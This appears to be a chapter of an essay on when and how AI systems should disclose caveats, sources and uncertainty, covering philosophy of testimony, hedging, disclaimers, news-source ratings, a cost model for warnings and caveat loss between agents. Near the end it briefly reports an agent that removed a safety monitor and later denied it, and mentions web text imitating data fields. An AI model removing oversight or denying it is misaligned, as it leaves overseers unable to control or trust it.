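An answer can also mislead through what it leaves out. In *Logic and Conversation* (1975), the philosopher Paul Grice argued that listeners expect speakers to give as much information as the conversation needs and not to make claims without adequate evidence. In one of his examples, someone planning a holiday asks where a friend lives and hears "Somewhere in the South of France." The listener infers that the speaker doesn't know which town. Similarly, someone who sends a system a photograph of their medication and is told "These are 20 mg tablets" will infer that the system read the number in the photograph.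 If it didn't, the inference is false even if the sentence is true, and a few words about where the number came from would have prevented the mistake.

Jennifer Lackey (2011) argues in *Assertion and Isolated Secondhand Knowledge* that even a reliable expert sometimes has to mention that a claim is secondhand. In one of Lackey's cases, an oncologist tells a patient that he has pancreatic cancer. The diagnosis is correct and comes from a competent colleague, but the oncologist has not studied the test results and couldn't explain them. Lackey accepts that the oncologist knows the diagnosis but argues that stating it flatly is still improper, because the patient is entitled to expect more from a specialist.

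A critic could reply that this duty applies to doctors, not to speakers in general. Few people mind when a stranger on a platform repeats what someone else told them about the next train without saying that it is secondhand. So the case for disclosure is stronger when people use an AI system as they would an expert, as many do for medical questions.

Philosophers also disagree about when listeners may believe what they hear. In *Against Gullibility*, Elizabeth Fricker (1994) argues that listeners must watch for signs that a speaker is insincere or out of their depth. In *Content Preservation*, Tyler Burge (1993) argues that listeners may accept a claim unless they have stronger reasons not to. Disclosure is useful on both views. Fricker's listeners would struggle to spot a guess, because a fluent sentence looks the same whether the model read a figure or guessed it. Burge's listeners are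 entitled to accept a guessed figure, but only because the model did not tell them it was a guess.

Disclosure matters more when a model has many users, and OpenAI's systems already interacted with hundreds of millions of people in 2025. A model that habitually omits a caveat may mislead nearly everyone who sends it a similar photograph, whereas a pharmacist who forgets one misleads a single customer. A second opinion may not help if it comes from the same chatbot, because two relatives who get the same answer from it still have only one source.

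### Clutter and disclaimers

Scale also multiplies the time wasted on useless warnings. If a caveat takes three seconds to read and appears on 100 million answers, people spend about 83,000 hours reading it. Horn (2026), in *Performative faux-sophisticated hedging and minor reflexive disagreeableness in frontier models*, complains that the leading models constantly qualify claims that are simply true. In Horn's example, Claude Opus 5.5 calls a literal claim wrong but a weaker version "plausible and worth taking seriously". This is one user's impression, and Horn didn't count cases, but OpenAI has heard similar complaints. In March 2026 it updated GPT-5.3 Instant to reduce unnecessary caveats, among other changes, and credited user feedback.

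Horn objects to caveats that have little connection with whether the claim is true. That objection doesn't apply to a caveat that reports an actual defect. OpenAI's 2025 examples make a similar distinction. They treat it as a minor fault if a model correctly recalls a well-known string of characters but adds "If I remember correctly", and as a violation if a model is unsure whether every line of a poem has the right number of syllables but doesn't say so.

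A more cynical worry is that companies will use disclosures to shift blame. A notice that "AI can make mistakes" gives the company something to cite after an accident, but users can't act on it. Developers can check whether a warning identifies the defect and what to do about it, as in "Glare hides the number, so tilt the bottle." A warning like "Consult a professional before relying on this answer" mainly protects the company, unless the question calls for a professional.

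Disclaimers may also give companies less legal protection than they hope. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had misinformed a passenger about discounts for bereaved travelers. The chatbot's reply linked to a page with the correct policy, and the airline argued that the passenger could have checked it. A Canadian tribunal held the airline liable anyway. One small case doesn't settle the law, but it supports treating disclosure as an addition to accuracy rather than a substitute for it.

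### False precision and confidential sources

A statement about evidence can look more exact than it is. If a model rates one source's quality at 73% and another's at 71%, readers are likely to compare them, although the difference may not be defensible. OpenAI's default against percentages avoids this problem, but hedging only in words also has a drawback, since vague warnings reduced readers' trust more than ranges did.

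A system can usually avoid both by describing the defect. "The last digit is unreadable" and "This page is from 2023" are precise without a score. When a number has a basis, such as a detector's measured error rate, the system should give it. It should also give a probability to a user who asks for one, which OpenAI's rule allows.

Some sources are confidential. A company's assistant may draw on a personnel file that the person asking has no right to see, and even mentioning the file could reveal something. KIberblick describes a related example from the new Model Spec, in which a user once told the model that she was pregnant and the model must not reveal this in a message it drafts to her colleagues. A disclosure that suits a private answer can therefore breach privacy in an email.

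When a source is confidential, an AI system can describe it without naming it, as newspapers and intelligence agencies do. It could write, "This figure comes from an internal report from March that I can't share. The report gives no source for it." The reader then learns the report's age and main weakness. If even that would reveal too much, the system can state that the answer relies partly on material it can't describe. The reader can't judge that material but knows that it exists.

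### Who decides which sources are weak?

Ratings of news sites cause the fiercest disputes. NewsGuard's journalists score each site out of 100 on nine criteria. The most heavily weighted, at 22 points, is whether the site avoids repeatedly publishing false or egregiously misleading content. Others cover how it corrects errors, whether it separates news from opinion, and whether it discloses its owners.

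Conservative critics in the United States accuse NewsGuard of bias against right-wing outlets and of cutting off their income by selling its ratings to advertisers. In November 2024 Brendan Carr, who became chairman of the Federal Communications Commission two months later, called NewsGuard part of a "censorship cartel". The Federal Trade Commission demanded documents from the company in 2025, and NewsGuard sued the agency in February 2026, arguing that the investigation violated its right to free speech.

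NewsGuard replies that its criteria are apolitical, that it publishes its reasons and contacts sites for comment before criticizing them, and that some conservative outlets score higher than liberal ones. These are good answers to a charge of deliberate favoritism, but they don't rule out bias in choosing which false stories to look for or deciding what counts as "egregiously misleading". NewsGuard also has an interest in people relying on its ratings because it sells them.

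Independent evidence suggests that people agree about sources more than the dispute implies. For *Fighting misinformation on social media using crowdsourced judgments of news source quality* (2019), Pennycook and Rand asked ordinary Americans how much they trusted various news sites and gave Democrats and Republicans equal weight. The combined ratings correlated at 0.90 with those of professional fact-checkers. But agreement was strongest about the difference between mainstream outlets and hyperpartisan or fake ones, so the study doesn't show that a fine distinction between two large newspapers would be fair.

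A model can avoid much of this dispute by reporting facts about the page instead of a verdict on the publisher. Readers of any party can check that an article is an opinion piece, that a campaign group published it, or that it links to no evidence for its main figure. If the model uses a rating, it should name the rater, so that a reader who distrusts NewsGuard, for example, can disregard NewsGuard's ratings. The model must also apply the same standard to every outlet, because mentioning funding only for conservative sites would be misleading even if every statement were true.

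### When is a warning worth its cost?

OpenAI's ranking lacks the size of the gaps between its ranks, which a worked example can supply. Suppose a system's reading of a label is 90% likely to be right, and acting on a right answer is worth 1 to the user. Taking a new photograph would settle the matter, but would take time and trouble worth 0.3. The harm from an error depends on the use. A wrong dose of a vitamin may hardly matter, but a wrong dose of a heart drug might be very dangerous.

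| Choice | If an error costs 20 | If an error costs 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Act on the reading | 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 20 = −1.1 | 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.8 |
| Take a new photograph | 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 | 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 |

When an error costs 20, the user is much better off with a new photograph, so the system should speak up. When it costs 1, the user should act on the reading even after hearing about the glare, so a warning adds little. With $p$ for the chance that the reading is right, $L$ for the cost of an error and $c$ for the cost of the photograph, a new photograph is the better choice when

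$$(1-p)(1+L) > c$$

The left side is the chance of an error multiplied by the difference in value between a right answer and a wrong one. In this example, relying on the reading and taking another photograph are equally good when the loss from an error is 2. If the loss is 20, the user should take another photograph unless the reading is at least 98.6% likely to be right.

The system often doesn't know how much harm an error would do, but the user may. Suppose an error would do 20 units of harm to one user in ten and 1 unit to each of the rest. If the system gives the reading without mentioning the glare, everyone acts on it, and the average result is 0.61. If it refuses to answer until it gets a better photograph, the average is 0.70. If it gives the reading and mentions the glare, and users then choose correctly for themselves, the average is 0.79. Even if reading the warning lowered everyone's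 result by 0.05, the average would be higher than if the system refused. This is a reason to prefer a qualified answer to a refusal, and it fits the experience in Thailand, where people made unnecessary journeys because the eye clinics had a strict rejection rule.

The users won't always choose correctly. If hardly anyone would act on a warning and a mistake could be fatal, the system may do better to require a new photograph.

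A specific warning is worth more than a vague one because it makes the next step more likely to work. Suppose an error has a value of −20, and a user who can't get a readable photograph gives up, which has a value of 0. If the system says only that the image is poor, the next attempt may have a 50% chance of success, so trying is worth 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. If the system mentions the glare and the chance rises to 90%, trying is worth 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6.

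The rule also depends on an accurate estimate of $p$. In the fog experiment, one small model reported 90% confidence when it was right only 38% of the time. If it applied the rule using 90%, it would stay silent in the low-cost case. At its actual accuracy, acting on the reading would be worth 0.38 − 0.62 = −0.24, well below the 0.7 for a new photograph. Developers should therefore base the decision on measured accuracy for similar inputs where possible, rather than on the model's stated confidence.

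### A clause, a label or a separate record

Once a system has decided to disclose something, it still has to choose where to put it.

| Format | Best use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Clause in the sentence | A defect that could change what the reader does | Too many clauses make an answer hard to read |
| Label beside the claim | Simple facts, such as "2013" or "opinion" | Readers may take a missing label as approval |
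| Detail on request | Search history, reasons and the full list of sources | Most readers never open it |
| Data field attached to the claim | Passing a caveat to another program | People see it only if the last program shows it |

An important caveat is safest in the same sentence as the claim, as in "Probably 20 mg, though glare hides the number," because it then stays with the claim, as GRADE's standard wording does. OpenAI's 2025 rules allow a model to put a qualifier either near the relevant part of a reply or at the end, but the end is a poor place for one that affects a dose or a payment.

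Labels work well for facts that software can supply without the model, and they work best when every source has one. If each link shows either a publication date or "date unknown", readers won't assume that an undated source is recent.

A model can keep its answers short by leaving details for users who ask for them. Under the October 2026 Spec, a model should give a full and accurate reply when a user asks how it used context. But models can't reliably report what influenced their answers, so the reply should come from the software's log where there is one. Readers rarely open these details, so any caveat that could change their decision should also appear in the answer itself.

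### Keeping caveats when agents pass work along

Many systems now divide a task among several AI agents, and each agent may summarize what it received. Suppose one agent reads photographs of invoices, a second compiles a list of payments, and a third sends the money. The first notes that the last digit of an account number is blurred and could be a 3 or an 8. The second copies the number without the caveat, so the third has no sign that the digit is uncertain.

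OpenAI's rule about changed bank details would catch the error if the supplier's correct number were already on file. For a new supplier, only the caveat that was lost could have stopped the payment. Even if each agent passes a caveat along 90% of the time, it gets through all four handovers only about 66% of the time. The doubts about Curveball were lost in much the same way, as reports moved from one office to the next.

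A data field could carry the caveat separately from the text, so that a summary can't drop it by accident. For the invoice, it might look like this:

| Field | Entry | Who writes it |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The account number ends in 38 | The model |
| Defect | The last digit is blurred and could be a 3 | The model or an image checker |
| Origin | Photograph 14, received December 2 | The software |
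| Remedy | Confirm the number with the supplier | The model |
| Changes | None | The software |

One of OpenAI's 2025 examples includes a small disclosure. A developer wants a piece of code translated, with no explanation around it. The model states its assumption about where the code will run in a comment, which the computer ignores but a programmer can read.

The software should copy the field forward automatically. An agent that removes a caveat should have to give a reason, as US intelligence analysts must when they substantially change a source descriptor. Relying on the agents to keep this record themselves would be risky. Constantin reports that in October 2026 OpenAI described an agent that removed a safety monitor and later denied it.

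The origin field also helps with copied sources. If three agents report the same figure and all three records lead back to one press release, the final system can count them as one source. But a web page could contain text that imitates a field, so the software should accept fields only from programs it can authenticate.

If systems preserve every caveat, false warnings accumulate along with true ones. If a checker wrongly flags 5% of sound claims and its errors are independent, a report built from 20 sound claims has a 64% chance of carrying at least one false warning. The final system should keep every caveat in the record but show the user only those that could change the decision. For the invoice, the user would see one question before the payment goes out: "The last digit of the account number is blurred. Can you confirm it with the supplier?"
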